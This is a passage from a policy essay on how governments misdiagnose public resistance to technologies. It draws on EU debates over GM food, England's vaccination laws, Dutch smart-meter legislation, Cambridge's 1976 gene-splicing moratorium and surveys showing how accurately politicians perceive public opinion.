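People predicted what would happen with GM food mainly from how institutions had behaved before. Their most common example was mad cow disease, or BSE. British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in March 1996 that the disease had probably spread to humans. Participants also mentioned pesticides, contaminated animal feed and, in France, water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They had concluded from such cases that officials declare products safe without admitting uncertainty, act only after a scandal, and make rules that people do not follow. They saw no sign that the authorities had learned from BSE, so they expected similar mistakes with GM food.

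*Public perceptions of transgenic products* (Marris 2001), by one of the PABE researchers, argues that people respond more to the conduct of the institutions behind a product than to the product itself. Marris had watched scientists present their work at a September 2000 workshop on using GM organisms to make medicines and other substances. Many began or ended with sweeping claims about the benefits to society, including the need to feed a growing population. They did not discuss whether people were going hungry because the world produced too little food or because the poor could not get it. PABE's participants had a similar doubt and saw the industry's promise to feed the world as a marketing ploy.

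People also used everyday knowledge of nature. They pointed out that bees fly between fields, and asked whether maize that killed one pest would kill other insects too and how soon pests would become resistant. Some groups raised these points before they became a public issue in their country. According to Marris and colleagues, experts had left some of the same questions out of early risk assessments and took them up only after the controversy began. This fits Bauer's view that resistance can alert people to a real fault.

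### How common were these views?

Focus groups can show how people reason, but not how many people share a view. The PABE team did not choose a representative sample, and its German groups all came from Baden-Württemberg and its Spanish groups from Catalonia. The sessions were also artificial, because most participants would not otherwise have spent two hours discussing GM crops.

The team's own expectations may have influenced the result. Its 1997 research proposal already suggested, largely on the basis of an earlier British study, that institutions' past untrustworthy behavior might shape people's views. The researchers also deliberately emphasized where their groups contradicted officials, and acknowledged that this oversimplified the picture. The similar findings across countries give the result some support, but all the teams used much the same script, which could have made the answers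 more alike.

The study included a group of people with scientific training in each country, to test whether scientific education made people less critical. These groups raised broadly the same concerns as the others. But their members did not understand genetic modification noticeably better than anyone else, so the comparison is weak evidence about how expert knowledge would affect people's views.

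Even if the groups were typical, people may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the past, because a government that mishandled cattle disease might still assess maize competently. PABE shows that people had understandable reasons for distrust, but it doesn't show that GM food was unsafe.

In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (2004), Gaskell, Allum and colleagues analyzed the 1999 Eurobarometer, a survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They grouped respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

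| View of GM food | Share of sample | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and no benefit | 62% | 83% opposed it |
| Both risk and benefit | 18% | 52% supported it |
| Benefit and no risk | 14% | 81% supported it |
| Neither | 6% | Not analyzed further |

About half of the people who saw both a risk and a benefit in GM food supported it. The researchers found no comparable group who supported it while thinking it useless. In a related analysis of several biotechnologies, support depended more on whether people thought an application useful and morally acceptable than on whether they thought it risky. Most of the public needed the benefits explained, but officials had assumed that everyone could see them and that only the risks needed explaining.

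The survey supports PABE's finding that doubts about the need for GM food were widespread. But risk can't be dismissed, since 80 percent of the sample saw a risk in GM food. The figures also don't prove that people opposed GM food because it seemed useless. As Gaskell and colleagues acknowledge, other research suggests that people who already dislike something tend to rate it as riskier, and they may rate it as less useful for the same reason.

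### What Danish politicians left out

Jesper Lassen, a professor at the University of Copenhagen who had studied Danish attitudes since the early 1990s, compared what the public said about GM food with what politicians said in 2002 and 2015 parliamentary debates on EU legislation. *Genetic engineering researcher* (2018), a summary from the university, reports that politicians talked mostly about risks and benefits, such as hardier crops, effects on organic farms and long-term dangers to the environment. They never raised one of the public's main objections, that GM food was unnatural because it crossed the barriers between species or created new types of organism.

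Lassen describes this objection as a "moral veto", meaning that people who hold it will reject GM food whatever its risks and benefits. PABE's groups also talked about crossing species barriers, but gave it less weight than other concerns. The two findings may be partly compatible. When PABE participants brought up the subject, they linked it to the difficulty of predicting how an organism that had never existed would behave. The 1999 survey also fits the idea of a veto, because no sizable group thought GM food immoral but still supported it.

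According to *Rethinking progress*, supporters of GM crops answer the charge of unnaturalness by pointing out that people have altered the genes of their crops since they began farming, and that plants exchange genes with other organisms in nature. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary crops are unaltered, but it is less persuasive to people like those in the PABE groups, who already thought modern farming had moved too far from nature and saw GM food as another step in that direction.

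Danish politicians may have understood the voters' objection but not raised it in parliament because they thought it a poor basis for law. They also had a legal reason to talk about risk, because until 2015 a national ban generally needed scientific evidence of danger, and the WTO had ruled against countries that lacked it. But a voter who followed the debates would not have heard anyone argue for setting the objection aside. Lassen says politicians need not give in to the public's view but should take its arguments seriously.

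### Did safety reviews and labels help?

The new laws did address some of the questions people had asked PABE's researchers. The 2001 directive required companies to plan how they would monitor a GM crop's effects on the environment after its release. The 2003 regulations required labels on food with GM ingredients, except for accidental traces of up to 0.9 percent. They also required records that would let officials trace and withdraw a product.

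The labels did not cover meat, milk or eggs from animals fed GM crops, although feed is the main use of those crops in Europe. Most shoppers therefore could not tell whether they were supporting GM farming. Labels on other food were rare because retailers had already removed GM ingredients from many products. People could avoid GM food more easily, but they had little chance to get used to seeing it.

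Evidence from the United States suggests that labels can reduce opposition when the products stay on the shelves. Vermont briefly required GM labels in 2016. In a 2018 article, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared survey answers there with those in the rest of the country and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19 percent in Vermont after the labels appeared. They thought the labels might have given people a sense of control. Vermont is one small state, but the result is a reason not to dismiss labels as a response to the wrong problem.

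The laws did less to address who decides and who pays. National governments voted on each application, but they regularly failed to reach the required majority for or against. The Commission then approved the product itself, without the support of most governments. The laws left compensation for farmers whose crops became mixed with GM varieties mainly to national law.

Officials who assessed GM products for approval also did not consider whether anyone needed them. Norway, which is outside the EU, has required its authorities since 1993 to consider whether a GM organism benefits society and contributes to sustainable development. Norway has approved almost no GM crops, so addressing the public's question about need does not necessarily lead to acceptance. The requirement also lets officials reject a safe product because they see no use for it, which is a serious drawback if they are bad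 at predicting what will be useful.

The new rules do not seem to have won people over. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, six years after approvals resumed, 61 percent of respondents disagreed that the development of GM food should be encouraged, and 70 percent called it fundamentally unnatural. By the early 2020s the EU had approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly as feed. But its farmers were growing only one commercially, almost entirely in Spain and Portugal. It was an insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which the EU had approved in 1998, before the moratorium.

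Concern may have declined since then. In 2010, 66 percent of people surveyed said they were worried about GM organisms in food, whereas in a 2019 Eurobarometer on food safety, only 27 percent chose GM ingredients as one of their main concerns. The real decline was probably smaller, because the 2019 survey limited people to a few concerns from a list. Nobody can say how much of the decline was due to the laws, since people may have worried less about a product they rarely saw.

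### Does knowing more change people's minds?

Supporters of GM food have a strong scientific case. *Rationalizing the GMO Debate* (2016) reports that long-term studies had found no validated evidence that GM crops did more harm to health or the environment than crops bred in other ways. So people who thought approved GM food was more dangerous to eat than other food were probably mistaken. But the safety evidence doesn't show whether correcting that mistake would have won them over, as the deficit model assumes.

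Some of the best-known evidence linking opposition to ignorance comes from *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), by the psychologist Philip Fernbach and colleagues. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, France and Germany. The strongest opponents scored lowest on a science quiz but rated their own understanding highest. This makes them hard to inform, because people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to learn about it.

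PABE's participants, by contrast, openly admitted how little they knew. Both findings can be true because Fernbach's result is about the most extreme opponents, while PABE deliberately chose people who were not involved in the dispute. American survey results from William Hallman of Rutgers University show both patterns. According to the National Research Council, people overestimated their knowledge of food production in general, but 55 percent said they knew little or nothing about GM food.

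A correlation between ignorance and opposition also cannot show whether one causes the other or something else, such as distrust, causes both. To address this problem, Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues taught undergraduates the science of GM food over five weeks in a 2019 study, and the students' attitudes became more positive. This is better evidence for the deficit model than any survey. However, students in a course may be more willing to learn than the general public, and a government cannot give everyone five weeks of lessons.

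Other evidence suggests that knowledge has only a small effect on attitudes. Gaskell and colleagues note that people who know more science tend to view it more favorably, but the link is often weak. Dominique Brossard, a communication researcher, told the workshop summarized by the National Research Council that knowledge explained little of the variation in American attitudes to GM food. Values can also matter more than knowledge. Dietram Scheufele described a study of attitudes to stem-cell research in which highly religious people who knew more about the subject were no more supportive than those who knew less.

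Officials were wrong to treat ignorance as the main obstacle to public acceptance of GM food. Many people did know little about it, and teaching them could have changed some minds. But lessons in genetics would not have covered who was liable for damage or whether regulators could control large companies.

### Were governments simply following voters?

A defender of the EU's policy could say that the reasons for opposition hardly mattered. On this view, most people did not want GM food, and democratic governments did what their voters wanted by restricting it, even if some officials were privately scornful of them. In the 1999 survey, about half of all respondents were opponents who saw risk and no benefit. The 2015 law then let each country make its own choice about GM crops.

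The moratorium was defensible as a short-term measure. Ministers understood that the public was unhappy with how GM food had arrived, and a pause gave them time to change the rules. The national bans were also defensible, since they let governments act on concerns about farming and land use without pretending that those concerns were about safety.

The defense is weaker for the system as a whole. The EU kept approving GM crops for import while most of its farmers could not grow them, so people who objected to the technology were still buying meat and milk that depended on it. Many people were also open to some uses. PABE's groups liked the idea of crops that needed less pesticide or helped poor farmers, but wanted evidence of these benefits. General hostility to GM crops gave companies little reason to develop such products for Europe. If GM crops were no more harmful than others, the restrictions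 were also stricter than safety required.

Whether the charge of misdiagnosis is fair depends on the date. In 1998 and 1999 ministers were responding to a fast-moving controversy, but some evidence about public views was already available. Researchers at Lancaster University had studied British views of GM food in 1996, and in October 1999 the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) told British policymakers that one of their problems was "inaccurate characterisation of public perceptions". The PABE results became public in May 2002, according to Marris and colleagues' 2002 summary, more than a year before the EU adopted its regulations on GM food and labeling.

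After that, officials who still blamed opposition mainly on ignorance were contradicting research the Commission had paid for. This criticism applies best to the belief that the labels and monitoring in the new laws, along with better information about risk, would be enough. It does not extend to the labels and monitoring themselves, which people had asked for.

### The law on gene-edited plants

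Like the Red Flag Act, the 2001 directive later caused a problem because it also covered techniques developed after it. Gene editing lets breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such techniques fell under the GM rules. A Commission study concluded in 2021 that those rules were unsuitable, partly because laboratories sometimes cannot distinguish an edited plant from one with a natural mutation.

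The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), creates two categories of plants. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the GM rules. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still need approval and labels, and national governments can still ban growing them. According to the European Commission, the law took effect on July 16, 2026, and will apply from July 17, 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old rules.

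Some parts of the law address concerns that PABE's groups raised 25 years earlier. Participants asked whether crops that tolerate weedkiller would lead farmers to use more of it, and whether insect-killing crops would harm other insects. The new law keeps both kinds of plant out of category 1, for much the same reasons. Developers must also disclose the patents they know of, which helps show who stands to profit. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) says there are safeguards to keep the plants affordable and give farmers fair access to them.

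In a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), critics said that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". Earlier research gives some support to their concern about consumers. Seed from category 1 plants must carry a label and the plants will appear in a public database, but food made from them needs no GM label. The EU justifies this by saying that these plants carry risks comparable to those of conventional ones. That is a reasonable argument about safety, but PABE's participants also wanted labels for other reasons, including being able to reject products from companies they distrusted.

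Shoppers may accept edited food without labels, especially if it offers benefits they can see, such as less gluten in wheat. Or they may feel, as many did in 1996, that someone has put a new kind of food in the shops without asking them. This can't be tested until the first products go on sale under the new rules, in the summer of 2028 at the earliest.

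## When has a government corrected its diagnosis?

The EU's laws on GM food left many of the public's objections unanswered. Governments in Victorian England, the Netherlands and Cambridge, Massachusetts, did better. Each at first misunderstood or only partly understood why people were resisting, then reconsidered and changed the rule. This took England about 30 years, the Netherlands three years and Cambridge seven months.

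### Compulsory vaccination in England

Smallpox vaccination meant deliberately infecting a child with cowpox, a mild disease that protects against smallpox. It had been free in England since 1840, but many parents did not have their children vaccinated, and in 1853 Parliament made it compulsory.

| Act | What it meant for parents who refused |
|---|---|
| 1853 | A fine of up to £1 for not having a baby vaccinated within three months |
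| 1867 | Repeated fines until the child was 14 |
| 1871 | Every district had to employ an officer to find unvaccinated children |
| 1898 | No more than two fines, and none for parents who convinced magistrates that they objected on grounds of conscience |
| 1907 | A signed declaration was enough for an exemption |

The 1853 law treated missed vaccinations as neglect, and a fine is a sensible way to prompt parents who have put it off. After 1867 the heaviest penalties fell on parents who had decided against vaccination. Magistrates fined Charles Hayward of Ashford, Kent, 37 times between May 1885 and February 1889. According to Hansard's *The Vaccination Acts*, the fines came to just over £63, which was more than a farm laborer earned in a year. Parents who did not pay could lose their furniture or go to jail.

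In *Bodily Matters* (2005), the historian Nadja Durbach explains why many working-class parents objected to vaccination. The officials who ran public vaccination also ran the Poor Law, which people associated with the workhouse. Doctors usually took fluid from the blister on one child's arm and put it into the next child's, which occasionally spread other diseases, including syphilis. Many opponents also wrongly believed that vaccination did not work. Smallpox killed about 42,000 people in England and Wales in 1871 and 1872, and it was much deadlier for those who had never been vaccinated.

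In 1871, Parliament came close to limiting repeated fines for parents who refused to vaccinate a child. A Commons committee heard from opponents and concluded that vaccination was effective, but it advised magistrates to stop after one full fine or two smaller ones for the same child. The Commons agreed, but the House of Lords removed the limit by a single vote in a nearly empty chamber. In 1875 the Local Government Board, the department responsible, suggested that local officials in Evesham think carefully before prosecuting the same parents again. The law still allowed repeated fines, although the government knew by then that they did not persuade convinced objectors.

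Resistance centered on Leicester, where opponents formed an Anti-Vaccination League in 1869. Prosecutions there rose from two that year to more than 1,100 in 1881. Under the town's alternative, the "Leicester method", officials took each new patient to an isolation hospital and quarantined the family and other contacts (University of Leicester, *Smallpox in Leicester*, 2015).

In February 1885 a member of Parliament asked for an inquiry into the vaccination laws. George Russell, answering for the government, linked the "strong anti-vaccination feeling" in Leicester and similar towns to their lack of recent epidemics, according to Hansard. Complacency probably played a part, but many Leicester residents had also concluded that vaccination had failed them after smallpox killed more than 300 people there in the early 1870s, when most of the town's children were vaccinated.

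A month later, tens of thousands of people joined a protest in the town. According to *Anti-Compulsory Vaccination Demonstration at Leicester*, a newspaper report from the time, people who had been in prison for seven to 30 days walked first, followed by parents whose goods the authorities had seized, and then by those who had paid fines. Behind them came some of the town's Poor Law guardians, the elected officials who were supposed to enforce the law. The guardians afterward voted 26 to 8 to stop prosecuting, according to *Death by Non-Vaccination*. The Local Government Board did not respond, though its medical officer had asked in a report written before the protest whether to relax repeated penalties.

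Other towns also stopped prosecuting. Nationally, the share of babies not recorded as vaccinated, dead or medically excused rose from about one in 20 in the early 1880s to about one in five by 1897.

### The Royal Commission and the conscience clause

The government finally appointed a Royal Commission in 1889. Its members included opponents of compulsory vaccination, and it questioned 187 witnesses over seven years. It was asked to examine the effects of vaccination, the alternatives and the objections, according to a Westminster health officer's *Annual report upon the public health & sanitary condition*.

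Eleven of the 13 remaining commissioners signed the final report in 1896. They found that vaccination protected people against smallpox. Isolation might help as an addition, they wrote, but whether officials could rely on it instead was "quite another thing" (quoted in the Wellcome Library's *London's Pulse*). The commissioners rejected the opponents' main medical claim but accepted that many parents who objected were sincere. They recommended exempting honest objectors while continuing to penalize parents who were merely careless. Four commissioners wanted no compulsion at all.

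The commission also dealt with the practical complaints. It recommended that parents be able to insist on lymph from calves, so that their baby would not receive fluid from another child. It proposed raising the age limit from three months to six, and thought vaccination at home would be safer than at a public station.

Henry Chaplin, who had introduced the 1896 law on light cars, brought in the government's vaccination bill in 1898. The bill limited how many times parents could be fined for not vaccinating a child, but it had no exemption for conscience until members of the Commons pressed for one. The Lords removed the exemption, then accepted it. To get one, parents had to apply within four months of the birth and satisfy magistrates that they believed vaccination would harm their child's health. The Act also provided for vaccine made from calf lymph and for home visits.

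Magistrates issued more than 200,000 exemption certificates by the end of 1898, but vaccination still rose, from about 61 percent of births that year to about 75 percent in 1905. Safer lymph and home visits probably helped, and a smallpox epidemic in 1901 and 1902 frightened many people into accepting vaccination, so the exemption cannot explain the whole rise. But it did not cause the immediate collapse its critics had feared.

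The larger fall in vaccination came later. Some magistrates had refused certificates to parents who plainly qualified, and in 1907 Parliament replaced the hearing with a written declaration. By the start of the First World War, only about half of babies were being vaccinated.

The exemption's harm to public health is hard to separate from the harm done by the revolt that came before it. In Gloucester, where the guardians had stopped enforcing the law years earlier, smallpox killed more than 400 people in 1895 and 1896, many of them unvaccinated children. Those deaths, which came before the exemption, show what could happen when a town neither vaccinated its children nor isolated patients effectively. Leicester had only about 20 deaths in its 1892–93 outbreak, but it had a good isolation system and vaccinated hospital staff.

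Low vaccination rates left many more people exposed in the 1920s, when England had more than 10,000 smallpox cases in some years. Few patients died, because the strain then circulating was much milder than the older one. The exemption ended the persecution of people like Hayward, but it could have led to thousands of deaths with the older strain, so the low death toll was partly luck. Compulsory vaccination ended in 1948.

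### Smart meters in the Netherlands

The Dutch government corrected itself much faster. In 2008 it sent parliament smart-meter bills that would have made it a crime to refuse a meter. The meters would have sent electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour to the network operator, the company that runs the local grid. Operators would also have been able to cut off a home's power remotely.

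Ministers at first treated privacy as a question of how companies handled data. In June 2008 the Dutch Data Protection Authority advised that the plan broke the country's data protection law, partly because it did not require consent. Maria van der Hoeven, the economics minister, then required operators to get consumers' consent before passing the detailed readings to energy suppliers, though suppliers would still receive daily readings without it. The authority was satisfied, and the lower house passed the bills that July with little further debate about privacy.

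The Dutch consumers' association was not convinced and commissioned a study from Cuijpers and Koops, who therefore helped to shape the events they later described. The researchers tested the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, family life and the home. A government may interfere with these only for certain purposes and only where it is "necessary in a democratic society".

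Cuijpers and Koops argued that frequent meter readings show when people are at home and how many live there, and that the government had not shown it needed to collect such data from everyone to save energy. A display inside the home could show people their power use without sending the readings anywhere. They also found too little evidence of fraud to justify a remote off-switch in every home, and warned that hackers might misuse it.

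The Senate took up these arguments. Van der Hoeven had replied to the study in writing and considered some of its concerns unfounded, according to the Senate (Eerste Kamer). But in the debate Senator Reuten pointed out that the minister herself accepted that the bill intruded on privacy and that the energy savings were uncertain. According to the Senate, he concluded that this removed the economic justification for the intrusion. The prison term also alarmed senators. Van der Hoeven said she would deal with refusals "in a practical way", but did not rule out prosecutions.

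The Dutch Senate can reject a bill but cannot amend it. On April 7, 2009, it made clear it would not accept these bills as they stood, and van der Hoeven promised an amending bill to remove the obligation and the offense. She told senators that they were not voting on anything for the moment, according to the Senate (Eerste Kamer). Her ministry drafted the changes with the consumers' association, energy suppliers and network operators, according to a document from the lower house (Tweede Kamer).

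Parliament passed the revised laws in February 2011. Households could now keep their old meter or have a smart meter with remote reading turned off. They could also accept the standard arrangement, under which suppliers received a reading every two months, or agree to share more detail. Van Aubel and Poll explain in *Smart metering in the Netherlands* that the network operators later dropped the remote off-switch as well.

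Supporters of compulsion had warned that a voluntary program would reach only 30 percent of homes. In the RVO's *Marktbarometer Aanbieding Slimme Meters* (2021), a government survey of 2,098 people who had been offered a meter in 2020, 89 percent had accepted, 8 percent had refused, and 2 percent had turned off remote reading after installation. The survey may have missed some objectors, since only 27 percent of those invited replied. Operators also made it easier to accept by offering the meters free and street by street, instead of requiring people to apply. Even so, the 30 percent estimate was far too low.

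The most common reasons for refusing were satisfaction with the old meter (17 percent), a possible disadvantage for homes with solar panels (15 percent) and seeing no use for a smart meter (13 percent). The RVO did not list privacy among the main reasons. The new choices may have resolved the privacy objection for many people, though the survey cannot prove it. The agency also reported that in-home displays cut electricity use by about 2 percent and gas use by about 7 percent, which supports the alternative Cuijpers and Koops proposed.

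### The right to refuse a meter ends

The Netherlands has since made replacing analog meters compulsory again, under an energy law that took effect in January 2026. Netbeheer Nederland (2025), the association of network operators, says a meter must measure the power a home uses separately from the power it sends back to the grid. Many old meters run backward when solar panels produce a surplus, so the owner gets full credit for it. The rule that gives every solar household this credit ends on January 1, 2027, so people with these meters have a strong reason to keep them.

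About half a million households with solar panels were refusing to switch to a digital energy meter in July 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Weigeraars digitale energiemeter riskeren dwangsom van 1.650 euro* (2026). If they ignore repeated requests, the inspectorate (RDI) can charge them €550 up to three times, and then start again. Households without panels face charges of €100. *Vervanging oude energiemeter* (2026), RDI's guide for residents, explains that the charges are based on what people gain by delaying.

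This policy differs from the one the Senate resisted. The climate minister, Sophie Hermans, confirmed in an answer to parliament that people can still have remote reading turned off or choose a digital meter that cannot send data (Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026)). The government has kept the protection for people worried about privacy and aimed the penalty at people who are saving money. This remedy fits the diagnosis much better than the threat of six months in prison did, although a household that merely likes its old meter has lost a choice it had for 15 years.

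### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms and usually put them into bacteria. Some residents of Cambridge feared a new microbe might escape. Their mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to ban the research from the city.

Biologists had raised the alarm about the research, and they had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the risks. George Wald, a Nobel Prize winner on Harvard's faculty, opposed the research. The dispute was more than local politics or an ignorant panic, although it could easily have been dismissed as either because Vellucci had feuded with Harvard for years.

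The council held its first hearing on June 23, the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for such work. At a second hearing on July 7, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed either of the two highest levels of containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less risky experiments could continue. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The city instructed it to consider whether research at the second-highest level "may have any adverse effect on public health" and to examine the new federal guidelines.

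The board had seven or eight members, depending on the account. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead, but with stricter safeguards than the federal ones.

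The work took longer than the council had allowed. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* notes that the city extended the halt by three months. When the board reported to the council in January 1977, Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

In February the council passed an ordinance that included all eight of the board's recommendations. Under the City of Cambridge's text, laboratories had to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city committee on biological hazards and train their staff. The federal guidelines applied mainly to research with federal funding, but the ordinance covered everyone working in the city. The vote was unanimous, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even Vellucci voted in favor.

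The ordinance did not drive the research away. When companies wanted to use the technology for manufacturing in 1980, the council revived the board to study it, according to *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980). The city adopted rules for commercial work the next year and later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology. Clear rules may have reassured companies, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted many of them anyway. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still provides for the safety committee, under a slightly different name.

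The dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years, so the halt probably prevented no disaster. It delayed some experiments by seven months, but it got the council a law that both sides could vote for.

The board also had weaknesses. Cambridge Day notes that scientists who favored the research presented a more polished case, and a lay panel can mistake a better presentation for better evidence. The board also depended on the question it was given, as would the citizens' panels some people now propose for AI. The city asked about health, so the board had less reason to consider who would profit from the technology or whether people should alter living things at all, and both objections returned with GM food.

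### What made the corrections possible

The Royal Commission and the Cambridge board each heard opponents of a new technology, rejected the claim that it should be abandoned, and still found that the opponents were partly right. Ministers in 1812 refused to hold such an inquiry into the knitters' complaints. The Poor Law commissioners of 1832 did ask about the causes of unrest, but misread the answers.

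An inquiry can also reach the right answer without the government acting on it. The 1871 committee recommended an end to repeated fines, and so did the Royal Commission in an interim report in 1892, but parents had to wait until 1898 for the change. The delay also hurt supporters of vaccination, because many local officials stopped enforcing the law while the commission sat, leaving England with neither effective compulsion nor a system of exemptions. Cambridge acted sooner because its council had commissioned the report, had to decide when the halt would end, and could turn the recommendations into law itself.

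The halt worked because it was narrow and someone had a task to finish before it expired. It was extended twice, briefly each time. By contrast, the EU's moratorium on GM crops had no end date, and the British Parliament kept renewing the temporary Red Flag Act without fixing it.

In the Netherlands the upper house forced the change, but in Britain the House of Lords had twice voted to keep penalties for convinced objectors. The Dutch senators were able to do this partly because they had an independent study that explained what was wrong with the bills, and because the minister could not pass them without their consent. The Dutch lower house had voted before that study existed.

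A right to refuse keeps supplying evidence after the law has passed, which the other methods cannot do. The exemption certificates showed how many English parents objected strongly enough to go before a magistrate. Dutch refusals showed that the remaining resistance had more to do with money than with privacy. But this right works best when the person who refuses bears most of the consequences. An unvaccinated child can infect others, and a household with solar panels and an old meter leaves other customers to pay part of its bill. Individual exemptions were impossible in Cambridge because residents could not opt out of living near a laboratory.

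## Why do legislators misread opposition?

The commission that reviewed England's vaccination law and the board that reviewed gene splicing in Cambridge spent months or years hearing from opponents. Legislators rarely have that much time, so they rely on letters, meetings, lobbyists, the news and their own sense of what voters think. Political scientists have tested that sense by asking politicians to guess how many people support a policy and comparing the guesses with surveys.

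This tests diagnosis only indirectly, because a politician can know that most voters oppose a technology without knowing why. But politicians who misjudge whether people object are unlikely to be better at judging why they object, which is harder to find out.

### How well do politicians know public opinion?

*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports an October 2014 survey of about 1,800 candidates for American state legislatures, 685 of whom already held office. Each candidate estimated what percentage of people in the district would agree with statements on issues such as gun control, abortion and immigration. A separate survey had asked 56,200 members of the public nearly identical questions.

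The largest error concerned background checks for all gun sales. In the average district, 84.3 percent of people supported them, but politicians' average estimate was 48.5 percent, about 36 points too low. Politicians thought about 52 percent of people opposed the checks, when about 16 percent did.

On average, politicians overestimated support for the conservative position on all seven issues in the 2014 survey, though the error was only 7 points for same-sex marriage. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, but Democrats usually overestimated conservative support too. Politicians knew roughly how their district compared with others. Those in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, but they still tended to place voters too far to the right.

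Polls can overstate the support a policy would have in an actual vote. In 2016, Maine's voters narrowly rejected a ballot measure requiring background checks on private gun sales, and Nevada's voters approved a similar one by less than a percentage point. Some politicians may have been estimating the result of such a vote, in which case their answers look much more accurate.

In *Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues reduced this problem by asking politicians what a representative survey would find. They interviewed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. The Belgian, Canadian and German politicians estimated general public opinion on eight proposals, which gave 488 usable sets of answers. These politicians were off by 17.6 percentage points on average. Ordinary citizens given the same task were off by 20.9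 points, and random guesses would have been off by about 30.

The 866 politicians put the majority on the wrong side 29 percent of the time. Seventy percent of these mistakes involved proposals on which at least 60 percent of the public took the same side, so most were not close calls. The politicians were no better at estimating the exact level of support among their own party's voters. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2024) found that most of them also overestimated how conservative the public was. The results for Canada and Germany are less certain because only about one in six of the politicians invited there took part.

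Members of Congress depend on their staff to tell them what voters want. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 101 senior aides from 91 offices. Ninety-one percent of the aides underestimated support for background checks in their district or state, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide, even though more than 80 percent said constituents' opinions or messages weighed heavily in their advice. Aides with long experience did no better than newcomers. Fewer than one in ten of the aides invited to take part replied, so the exact percentages may not hold for Congress as a whole.

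These findings may not fully apply to new technologies. Most of the questions concerned familiar partisan disputes, whereas opposition to a technology often crosses party lines, and politicians have had less time to learn what people think of it. The conservative tilt may also be specific to the period studied. Broockman and Skovron did not find it in older American data from 1958, 1992 and 2000, though those surveys had serious limitations.

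### Who gets in touch

Part of the error may come from who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, 43 percent of Republicans in districts with a Republican House member said they had contacted that member, compared with 30 percent of Democrats. Republicans made up half the people in these districts but 62 percent of those who contacted their member. A member who treated these people as a fair sample of the district would overestimate the Republican share by 12 points. Gun owners were also nearly twice as likely as other people to have contacted an official about gun policy, which may help explain the large error on background checks.

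Broockman and Skovron consider this explanation tentative. Their contact figures are for Congress, while their estimates come from state politicians, and they had no data on who contacted each politician they surveyed. But they cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents changed how legislators voted, so contact can matter.

In a dispute over technology, officials may overestimate a small group that writes to them constantly or overlook a large one that never writes. They may also assume that everyone shares the writers' reasons. Many European officials based their impression of public opinion on GM food partly on the campaigners they met at work.

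Officials' own opinions also influence their guesses about public opinion. Aides in the congressional survey who supported a policy gave higher estimates of public support, relative to the true figure, than aides who opposed it, by 17 to 36 points depending on the issue. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes a similar finding by Alexander Furnas about government officials, lobbyists and media figures. An official who thinks a technology is plainly useful may therefore assume that most people agree, and attribute resistance to special causes such as ignorance or agitators. This may be one reason the Danish politicians in Lassen's study never mentioned that voters found GM food unnatural.

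### Informants with something to gain

Some people who inform officials want a particular response. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

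Companies increasingly organize such letters, so an aide could mistake a lobbying campaign for local opinion. Each version of the question went to only 17 to 36 aides, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance would not easily explain a gap this large.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups also made larger errors. But the business groups in the survey mostly took conservative positions, so the researchers could not separate their influence from that of conservative groups. The groups may have misled the aides, or the aides may have sought out groups they already agreed with.

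Opponents of a policy can exaggerate too. In 2009 a group affiliated with the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, wrote a memo about its plan to "pack the hall" at its representative's public meeting. It advised other groups to make their representatives feel that a majority opposed President Obama's agenda.

An informant may also profit from alarm. A paid spy, for example, needs something to report. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, such as the disguised militiaman who encouraged arson in 1812, rather than from experiments like the one with the letters.

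### When a few attacks stand for a movement

Officials are more likely to hear about violent opposition than peaceful opposition because police record crimes and newspapers cover them, while nobody records quiet disapproval. If 10,000 people oppose a project and 20 of them damage property, the police file will list only those 20 and omit the peaceful 99.8 percent. The secret committees of 1812 worked from records like these.

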